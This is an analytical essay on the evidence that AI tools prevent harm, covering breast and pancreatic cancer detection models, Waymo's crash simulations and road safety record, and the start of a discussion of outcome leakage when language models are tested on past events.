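The AI in the Swiss study, a different product, gave scores of 50 or more out of 100 to 25% of these cancers and to 13% of women without cancer, so it did a little less than twice as well as chance. Radiologists had already discussed more than half of the high-scoring cases in conference at the time, which leaves 13 of the 119, or 11%, where the score might have given them new information. Sixteen of the 119 women had come back for further tests after the original mammogram, including biopsies in some cases, but the doctors had not found the cancer. For those women, the failure came at a step in the prevention chain after detection.

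An AI tool can also flag the mammogram of a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong site. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covers 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms. The AI marked the true site in 16 of them and only a different site in 11. Counting flagged examinations would give 27 successes, but in 11 of those a biopsy of the marked site would have found no cancer.

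Better programs do not necessarily find more of these cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that, in Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% for the older version, so the program had improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

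### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the whole screening process. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with the AI program Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, this takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer readings, close to the 44.2% reduction the trial measured.

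*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the figures for detection and workload. The trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, required two more years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published it in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
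|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Capture rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Interval cancers were 12% lower, about 82 cases against 93, but the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial tested only whether AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and AI narrowly passed. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to show that a 12% fall was real.

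The 12% is between the retrospective estimates of 4.7% and 19.3%, but the trial can't distinguish any of these figures from zero. The retrospective estimate also adds the program to two radiologists, while the trial used it to replace one of them for most women. The trial's radiologists decided for themselves whom to recall. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, they recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so they were not following up the tenth of women that the 19.3% estimate requires.

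ecancer's announcement, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, was less cautious than the paper. It said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The headline rests on counts such as 38 large interval tumours with AI against 48 without it, and 43 of the more aggressive types against 59. These differences all favour AI, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

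None of this is a reason for a health service to reject the program. Radiologists are scarce, and the program does at least as well as a second radiologist on nearly every mammogram, without more false alarms. That case for buying it doesn't depend on a claim about prevented harm.

### Why an earlier diagnosis is not a life saved

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 in the following two years. That is about seven extra diagnoses for each interval cancer avoided. Even if interval cancers fell by 35%, the favourable end of the margin of error, only about 0.6 of the extra 1.4 would otherwise have become interval cancers. The others would have been found at the next screening round, years later, or never. Whether finding them early helped depends on which of these would have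 happened, and three well-known effects make early detection look better than it is.

Lead time lengthens measured survival even when the patient dies no later. Suppose a woman is diagnosed at 63, after she feels a lump, and dies at 65. Her measured survival is two years. If a program had found the same tumour when she was 60 and she had still died at 65, her measured survival would have been five years. If all of a hospital's patients were like her, average survival would more than double without anyone living longer.

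Length bias arises because slow tumours are easier to catch. A slow tumour may be visible on a scan for years before it causes symptoms, while a fast one may be visible for only months. In an invented example, 100 slow tumours are visible for four years before symptoms, 100 fast ones are visible for six months, and patients are screened every two years. Screening catches all the slow tumours and a quarter of the fast ones. If 90% of patients with slow tumours and 30% of those with fast ones live ten years regardless of when treatment starts, the ten-year survival rate will be 78% among patients whose tumours screening found and 30% among the rest, even though screening helped nobody.

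The old-scan studies are open to the same effect, since a tumour already visible two years before diagnosis is likely to be one of the slower-growing ones. Lång and colleagues checked something close to this. Of the 35 women in their set who died or whose cancer spread to distant organs, the program had located the tumour in eight (23%), about the same share as in the whole set. That is mildly reassuring, though 35 is a small number.

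Overdiagnosis means finding a tumour that would never have caused harm, because it grows too slowly or because the patient dies of something else first. The patient then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, without benefit. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, and they are all counted as cured.

A retrospective study can hardly include an overdiagnosed patient, because it starts from people whose cancers came to light. Once the program runs on everybody, it will also mark harmless tumours, which raise its capture rate because they count as cancers found. If all of MASAI's 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had been harmless and interval cancers had not fallen at all, the capture rate would still have risen from 74% to 78%.

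An expert panel judged in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". Their invasiveness is some evidence of benefit, since tumours that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue are the ones most often suspected of being harmless. Small size and clear lymph nodes are much weaker evidence, because an overdiagnosed tumour would have them too. The next screening round would be more informative. If AI had only brought diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round, and the two groups' totals should become equal over the years. Any surplus that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

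### A pancreas that looks normal

Pancreatic cancer is rare and seldom causes early symptoms, so doctors usually find it after it has spread. *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer* gives a five-year survival rate of 44% when the tumour is confined to the pancreas, 16% when it has spread nearby, and 3% when it has reached distant organs.

In April 2026 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, announced an AI model that can help specialists detect pancreatic cancer on routine CT scans "up to three years before clinical diagnosis". The model, REDMOD, outlines the pancreas automatically, measures 40 features of its texture and combines them into a score. According to *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (2026), it flagged 73% of patients whose scans doctors had read as normal and who were later diagnosed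 with the cancer, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two radiologists who read the same scans flagged an average of 39%.

The release from BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, describes a test on 219 patients and 1,243 people without the disease, but most of them were in the set used to train the model. The independent test had 63 patients and 430 others, so the 73% is 46 patients out of 63. "Up to three years" reflects the choice of scans, which were taken three to 36 months before diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the longest lead times are based on few cases. Every patient in the study happened to have an abdominal scan in those years, so the 73% leaves out people who had none, whom the program could not have helped.

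REDMOD is still an impressive piece of work. All 63 scans had got past a radiologist once, and the signal appears to be real.

The "low-prevalence setting" in the title was a test set with one patient for every seven people without the disease. That proportion is low compared with the half-and-half mixes common in such research, but much higher than it would be in a clinic. The Mayo team wants to use REDMOD on people over 50 who have just developed diabetes, which can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer. According to *Early Detection Initiative*, the published design of an American screening study, doctors diagnose pancreatic cancer in 0.5% to 1% of this group within three years.

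REDMOD also flagged 18.9% of people without the disease. Applying its two error rates to 10,000 people in different groups gives very different precision.

| Group of 10,000 | People with cancer | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own mix | 1,278 | 933 | 1,648 | 36% |
| New diabetes, 1% | 100 | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% |
| New diabetes, 0.5% | 50 | 37 | 1,881 | 1.9% |
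| General US population | 6 | 4 | 1,889 | 0.2% |

The last row assumes about 67,530 US diagnoses this year, the estimate in O'Sullivan (2026), *AI model may predict pancreatic cancer risk up to 5 years*, or roughly 0.06% of the population over three years. No one proposes to scan everybody for this disease. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening adults who have no symptoms and are not known to be at high risk.

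In the rows for new diabetes, which are the ones that matter, a flag raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to almost 4%. That is useful, but doctors would have to follow up 27 flagged people to find one with cancer, and it isn't clear how. The scan looks normal, so there is no visible lump to biopsy. In GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, the study's senior author, Ajit Goenka, said a flag could lead to closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or a biopsy using an ultrasound probe passed down the throat. He also said that nobody had yet defined such a pathway or tested the model at the cancer rate expected in practice.

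Part of the problem can be fixed. The researchers set REDMOD's threshold using the Youden index, which maximises the sum of the capture rate and the share of healthy people cleared, and so values a percentage point of each equally. Among 10,000 people with new diabetes, though, one point of the capture rate represents one patient, while one point of the share cleared represents 99 healthy people. A hospital could choose a stricter threshold and accept a lower capture rate. ENDPAC, a risk score doctors already use for new diabetes, would also help by narrowing the group before anyone has a scan. If it raised the frequency of cancer in that group to 3%, say, REDMOD's precision would be about 11%.

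### Predictions from medical records

Other programs look for pancreatic cancer in ordinary medical records, and O'Sullivan describes one that is said to identify people at higher risk up to five years ahead. A review by Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, found that the precision of such models was consistently below 1% across studies at the disease's frequency in the general population.

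The best-known model was trained on the diagnosis codes of about six million people in Denmark. Its AUROC, the measure used for sepsis alerts, was 0.88 for cancer within three years. This fell to 0.83 when the researchers left out codes from the last three months before diagnosis, presumably because some of those codes came from doctors who were already looking for the cancer, much as the sepsis alerts had lagged behind the clinician. The model scored 0.71 when it was applied to patients in another country without retraining.

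ENDPAC, by contrast, uses a patient's age and recent changes in weight and blood sugar, and reached 0.87 in the group its developers built it on. The populations differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a new model should have to beat ENDPAC on the same patients before anybody pays for it.

Another obstacle is getting flagged patients to follow up. Wu, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data*, invited 1,251 people whose estimated risk, based on their records, was 1% or more within 18 months to have scans and blood tests, and only 102 enrolled. More people might agree if their own doctor asked instead of a research team, but a flag can prevent very little if 92% of people don't act on it.

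### Two dozen cancers in Ningbo

A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has gone further and put an AI into daily use. Researchers at the technology company Alibaba developed the program, PANDA, which looks for tumours on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Wang reports in the New York Times article *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* that PANDA had read more than 180,000 scans since November 2024 and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up and found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives," the head of the pancreatic department, Zhu Kelei, told the newspaper.

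PANDA's precision is 1.7% (24 in 1,400), or 8% among the patients whom doctors followed up. That is very good for a disease this rare in people scanned for other reasons. It also flags fewer than one scan in 100, far below REDMOD's 19%, although PANDA's task is easier because it involves detecting tumours that are already visible.

Zhu's claim goes well beyond these figures. All the patients had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so some would soon have been diagnosed anyway. Wang reports that "several" of the scans had raised no alarm before PANDA flagged them, which suggests that PANDA added fewer than two dozen detections. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, said of an earlier PANDA study that some of its tumours should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. Even if PANDA alone had found all 14 early cancers, about six of those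 patients would be alive after five years at American survival rates for early tumours, and nobody could identify which of them, if any, owed their lives to the program.

Doctors dismissed about 1,100 alerts after looking at the scans, and Goenka worries that hundreds of healthy people may have faced the fear of cancer and invasive tests. That fear is harmful, but the number is probably lower than he suggests, since only about 300 cases went to follow-up. The hospital's more immediate problem is that it doesn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needs to come back.

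### Trials that follow patients forward

Mayo's trial of REDMOD, AI-PACED, began in March 2026. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists 100 participants, all with new diabetes and a high ENDPAC score. According to the National Cancer Institute, participants choose repeated scans and blood tests, blood tests only, or neither, and researchers follow their records for up to three years. People who are worried about their health may well choose the scans, which would make the groups differ from the start. With 100 participants, the trial may see only a handful of cancers. As a feasibility study, it can show whether patients turn up for scans and how many false alarms there are.

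A hospital in Hangzhou is testing PANDA's successor in a trial that aims to enrol 100,000 people and end in August 2027. According to the registry copy at Syfrah (2024), the trial has no comparison group, and its outcomes are accuracy, tumour stage and whether surgeons could remove the tumours. Lead time and length bias can improve the results for stage and surgical removal, but not for accuracy.

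The Early Detection Initiative, the largest study in people with new diabetes, uses ENDPAC and ordinary scans rather than AI. BiotechHunter's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer* lists 8,869 participants and a completion date of January 2028. The study's published design was a randomised controlled trial, but its official registry title is now "A Prospective Study". At the usual frequency of pancreatic cancer in this group, there should be between 44 and 89 cases among the participants.

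Khan and colleagues know of no study of pancreatic cancer in which using an AI changed the stage at diagnosis, the share of patients who had surgery, or survival. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that software can detect signs of some of these tumours months before a doctor does.

### Counting deaths

REDMOD's developers argue for going further, citing modelling in which survival more than doubles when the share of pancreatic cancers found while still localised rises from 10% to 50%. Survival rates by stage give a similar result if a third of the remaining cancers have spread nearby and two-thirds to distant organs, with overall survival rising from 11% to 26%. This assumes that patients whose tumours are newly found at the localised stage would have the same 44% survival rate as patients already diagnosed at that stage. Some of those patients have unusually slow tumours, which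 is why doctors caught them in time, and part of the gain comes only from measuring survival from an earlier date. A patient who would have died nine months after diagnosis would be recorded as a two-year survivor if diagnosed 16 months earlier, even if the date of death didn't change.

Finding pancreatic cancer earlier could save lives, because surgery can cure it only before it spreads. But we can only guess at the size of the benefit until a trial compares deaths among everyone randomly assigned to the tool with deaths among everyone assigned to usual care. The trial would measure survival from the day of assignment rather than the day of diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis couldn't make patients appear to live longer. Slow-growing tumours would be about equally common in both groups, and harmless tumours would add no deaths to either group unless the treatment itself was fatal.

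For breast screening, a trial that measures death or distant spread is nearly impossible. In Sweden, one round of ordinary screening of 100,000 women leaves about 176 interval cancers. In Lång and colleagues' set, 8% of interval cancers led to death or distant spread during follow-up, which would be about 14 women. The program had located the tumour in 23% of such cases, or about three women. Showing a drop from 14 to 11 would take almost two million women in each group. The extra cancers found at screening could add to the benefit, but probably not by enough to make the trial practical, and the program would be several versions old by the time the deaths could be counted. Interval cancers are therefore a sensible substitute outcome, and pooling MASAI with similar trials is the realistic way to estimate the 12% more precisely.

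Pancreatic cancer is different because it kills most patients within a few years. Among 10,000 people with new diabetes, about 100 will get it within three years, and at current survival rates about 87 of them will die of it within five years of diagnosis. If REDMOD flagged 73 of the 100, and all 73 then had the survival rate of a localised cancer, 23 fewer people would die in those five years, a reduction of about a quarter. This is the best case, because it assumes perfect follow-up and makes no allowance for length bias. A trial able to detect a one-fifth fall in deaths would need about 40,000 people in each group, which in total is nine times the number the Early Detection Initiative enrolled.

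## Fatal crashes replayed with a driverless car

Road deaths are harder to count than cancer deaths because they are so rare for the distance driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that US traffic has killed between 1.1 and 1.4 people per 100 million miles since 2014, or roughly one per 80 million miles. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, covered 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a serious crash. Human drivers would probably have killed nobody over that distance either, so the record is no evidence of how Waymo's death rate compares with theirs.

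In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs taxis, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. All six authors worked for Waymo, but they described their method and its weaknesses in detail, and there is now a long record of Waymo's driving on real roads to compare with the simulations.

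### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

The team started with every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, which prevented anyone from choosing the flattering ones.

| Step | Crashes left |
|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 107 |
| Authorities supplied usable records | 92 |
| The road had not changed too much since | 91 |
| At least one car that Waymo's could replace, on a mapped road with a limit of 45 mph or less | 72 |

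An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs and similar evidence. Its staff did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for, so they had no reason to make a crash easy to avoid.

Scanlon and colleagues then classed each party as an initiator, who made the first unexpected move (for example, turning left across oncoming traffic), or a responder, who had to react to it. They replaced one vehicle at a time, in 52 initiator roles and 39 responder roles, with 19 crashes supplying one of each. They never replaced motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or lorries.

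### Making the cars meet again

A naive replay would give the software credit for crashes it avoided only by luck. Suppose the human driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car pulled out 200 metres ahead. Waymo's car keeps to the limit, so it would reach the same spot three seconds later, when the other car might already have gone.

To correct for this, the researchers worked out where the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They then shifted the Waymo car's starting point so that, at its own normal speed, it would reach that spot at the moment of the collision. The car started too far back for its sensors to detect the other vehicle, and from there the software drove as usual.

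The other driver in the simulation never braked or swerved, even when the real driver had. This makes the test harder, since real drivers often react at the last moment. The team also ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

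The 100% result is the less impressive of the two. Of the 52 initiators, 36 were at intersections, where 12 had run a red light and 24 had crossed or turned in front of traffic when it wasn't safe. Others had drifted out of their lane. The simulated car avoided these crashes by stopping at the light, waiting for a gap or staying in its lane. That is worth confirming, but it mostly shows that the car follows the traffic rules it was programmed to follow.

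The responder role is a meaningful test because someone else creates the danger. In all four crashes that the software made less severe but did not prevent, a driver turned left in front of the Waymo car at the last moment. In one of them, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the Waymo car could have done little about it.

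Waymo's software did not need to brake or steer hard in 20 of the 32 crashes that it avoided as responder. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the original drivers may have been distracted, or that the reconstructions may be inaccurate. If the drivers were distracted, an alert human would have avoided many of these crashes too. In a follow-up on the same crashes, Waymo therefore modeled an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. This model is a much better baseline than the driver who crashed, but it starts from the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the emergency reaction.

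Press coverage left out most of this. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Simulated Real-World Crashes to Prove Its Self-Driving Cars Can Prevent Deaths*, the opening of a news report, said that replacing either vehicle in a two-car crash would "nearly eliminate all deaths". The simulations covered two-thirds of Chandler's fatal crashes, and someone could still have died in the crashes that were only made less severe.

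### What the result depends on

The simulated sensors performed as Waymo's sensors do on average, but real sensors sometimes perform worse, and a crash may happen at such a time. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software at first did not identify her correctly and then failed to predict that she would cross. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a passing van could not block the driverless car's view of a car about to turn. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the software avoided some intersection crashes by a small margin, and that slight changes could have reversed the outcome in either direction.

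The simulation also assumes that the initiator would have made the same mistake in front of a Waymo car. Someone who misjudged the speed of a car doing 65 might have judged a car doing 45 correctly, in which case the simulation understates the benefit. People may misread what a driverless car is about to do and make mistakes they would not make around a human driver. A year earlier, by contrast, Waymo simulated other road users' reactions where necessary when it replayed moments in which a test driver had taken the wheel (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020).

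The replay also assumes that a Waymo car would have been there. If the company's cars had driven 1% of Chandler's miles throughout the decade, they would on average have filled 0.9 of the 91 roles and prevented 0.8 of a crash. The city would probably have had 106 fatal crashes instead of 107. If every car had been a Waymo, the simulations imply that 65 to 72 of the 107 crashes would not have happened. The simulations did not cover 35 of the 107.

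Finally, every simulation starts from a crash that humans had, so the software could hardly do worse. The simulations leave out journeys on which nobody died, and a driverless car might have caused a crash on some of those. Similarly, testing an alarm only on disasters can't reveal false alarms. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say their results are not "a comprehensive safety impact estimate".

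### Why an insurers' institute expected only a third

A year before the Chandler study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published a much lower estimate. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes across the United States, all serious enough that an ambulance was called and at least one vehicle was towed. Driver error was the final failure in more than nine in ten, a figure people often cite as the share of crashes automation could remove.

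The institute's researchers sorted the errors into types and asked which a self-driving car would avoid merely because it has better sensors and cannot get drunk or fall asleep. Crashes caused only by failures to notice something made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver another 10%. Those advantages alone would therefore prevent about a third of the crashes, even if every car on the road were self-driving and every sensor worked perfectly.

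The researchers did not count these among the errors a driverless car would remove: misjudged gaps, wrong guesses about what others would do, speeding, following too closely and bad evasive manoeuvres. They reasoned that a company might build a car to drive the way its passengers like, which is often too fast. Decisions such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

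Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from how each study assumed a driverless car would drive. Waymo tested a particular car that obeys the speed limit and waits for a safe gap, while the institute imagined one that takes the same risks as people. For example, 24 of the Chandler initiators crossed or turned at the wrong moment. Waymo counted all of their crashes as preventable, but the institute would probably have classed many as errors of prediction or planning. The studies also covered different crashes. Waymo looked at deaths in a single city, and the institute used a national sample of mostly less severe crashes.

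The institute clearly stated that its estimate applied if automated systems "drive too much like people". Headlines such as *Self-driving cars will only prevent a third of all crashes* (Mahoney, 2020) omitted this condition. Mahoney also reports the industry's reply that its cars would prevent far more crashes, and Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* quotes an industry group's complaint that the study's assumption was wrong. Neither side could settle the dispute in 2020 because the answer depended on how companies would choose to program their cars.

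### The record on the road

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles in five areas, up to June 2026, and publishes the underlying data online.

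The human benchmark is based on police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's service covers, which excludes freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the researchers weighted each small area by Waymo's mileage there. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

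The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, but a Waymo car usually collides with someone outside the fleet, which adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

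The match is still imperfect because the benchmark matches areas rather than routes, although Quartz (2026) describes the humans as driving "identical routes". The benchmark also cannot adjust for the greater danger of late-night driving, because the mileage figures are annual averages.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
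| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. Its cars had three serious crashes where 58 were expected, a difference chance cannot explain. Even allowing for the small number, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The evidence for single cities is weaker. The 100% reduction in Atlanta, for example, means no serious crashes where about 1.9 were expected, which would happen by luck about one time in seven.

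These figures allow a check of the Chandler replay by type of crash. The replay involved fatal crashes and the road figures cover crashes with any injury, so only the pattern across crash types is comparable.

| Type of crash | Avoided in the replay | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 |
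| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 |

Waymo's crash record matches the pattern in the replay. Its cars have nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections and crashes involving no other vehicle, but they have only halved front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of their injury crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of a front-to-rear crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

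The replay was too optimistic in places, a limitation noted in the paper. The simulated car avoided every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, while the real cars have had 16 such crashes that caused injury, which is still about a tenth of the figure for human drivers.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

At 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, the middle of the US range, human drivers would have killed about 3.4 people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The figure for the streets where Waymo drives may be higher or lower, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

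Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but there were at most three, the number of serious crashes in its table. If there were none, the evidence would be borderline, since human drivers with an expected toll of 3.4 would also cover that distance without a death about one time in 30. If there was one, human drivers would do as well or better about one time in seven. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

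The distance needed depends on how much safer the cars really are. The table uses the same death rate, the 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and treats each death as a separate crash.

| True reduction in deaths | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | about 580 million |
| 50% | 25 | about 2 billion |
| 20% | 180 | about 14 billion |

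Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 10 billion miles, which is about right for detecting a modest improvement. Detecting a large one takes far fewer miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

Until then, the best evidence about deaths is the fall in serious injuries. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes could have as many fatal ones only if its serious crashes were far more likely to kill, which seems unlikely on city streets. This argument doesn't apply to freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo also cites the Chandler replay when answering a question about deaths, but the replay adds little now that there is a real record.

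### A crash prevented every eight days

With about 170 million miles on record, Waymo said its cars were preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. This is a counterfactual benefit claim about a tool in use, and the arithmetic is sound. Waymo's cars had about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and the fleet was driving just over four million miles a week.

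The claim assumes that an average human would otherwise have driven all of those miles. Some passengers would have taken a train, walked or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, the cars would be preventing one serious crash about every 18 days, which would still be a large benefit for a fleet of a few thousand cars. But the claim understates the benefit of trips where the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, because drunk drivers are far more dangerous than the average driver.

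On its data page, Waymo argues that extra driving would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates its case, because at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's staff wrote the 2025 paper, and the company has a financial interest in a flattering benchmark. The best outside check comes from IIHS, which had low expectations of driverless cars in 2020. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars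 had 64. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the institute chose its own method. The results varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where they drove few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

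The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limits. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, but Waymo did not use them during the study. Its cars are also often empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. Waymo has a good answer to the second point, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

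The institute's check still relies on Waymo for crash reports, which the law requires, and mileage, which the company volunteers. Other operators do not publish their mileage, so nobody else can work out their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This fits Waymo's results but cannot show whether the cars crash less overall.

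Insurance claims are useful because people outside Waymo file them, so a crash that the company failed to report could still lead to a claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Against humans in the newest cars, many of which brake automatically in an emergency, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The comparison with newer cars matters because the human average includes many old cars that will leave the road anyway. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

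### Stopped school buses

The road record, unlike the replay, includes any new kind of crash that the software causes. There cannot have been many such crashes up to June 2026, since Waymo's cars had only three serious crashes of any kind. But a crash count leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anybody.

In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said the corrected version had been running throughout its fleet since 17 November. The US road safety regulator later opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the query began on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 cars. According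 to the regulator, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but a software fault can appear in every car that runs the software, and so can a failed repair. The number of incidents alone doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for buses. To find out, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers on the same streets fail to stop for one.

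## Language models tested on events that have already happened

Waymo's software presumably contained no description of the Chandler crashes when it replayed them. But language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a huge collection of text that includes news stories and official inquiries about past disasters. An advocate can give a model the intelligence reports from before an attack, the financial news from before a market crash or the early notes on a patient who later died, and ask what will happen next. If the model names the attack, the crash or the disease, the advocate can say that the model would have foreseen the harm.

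Primer's claim about Manda Bay is hard to test by giving a large language model the reports from before the attack. The Pentagon published two inquiries into the attack in 2022, and the training text of any large model built since then probably includes them or press accounts of them. If the model warned of an attack, the warning could come from the old reports or from the inquiries, and it would look the same either way.

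When a language model is tested on a past event, information about the outcome can reach it through its training text, a search tool that fetches web pages, or the wording of the question. This is called leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three from published research that tested models on past events.

### What the training text already contains

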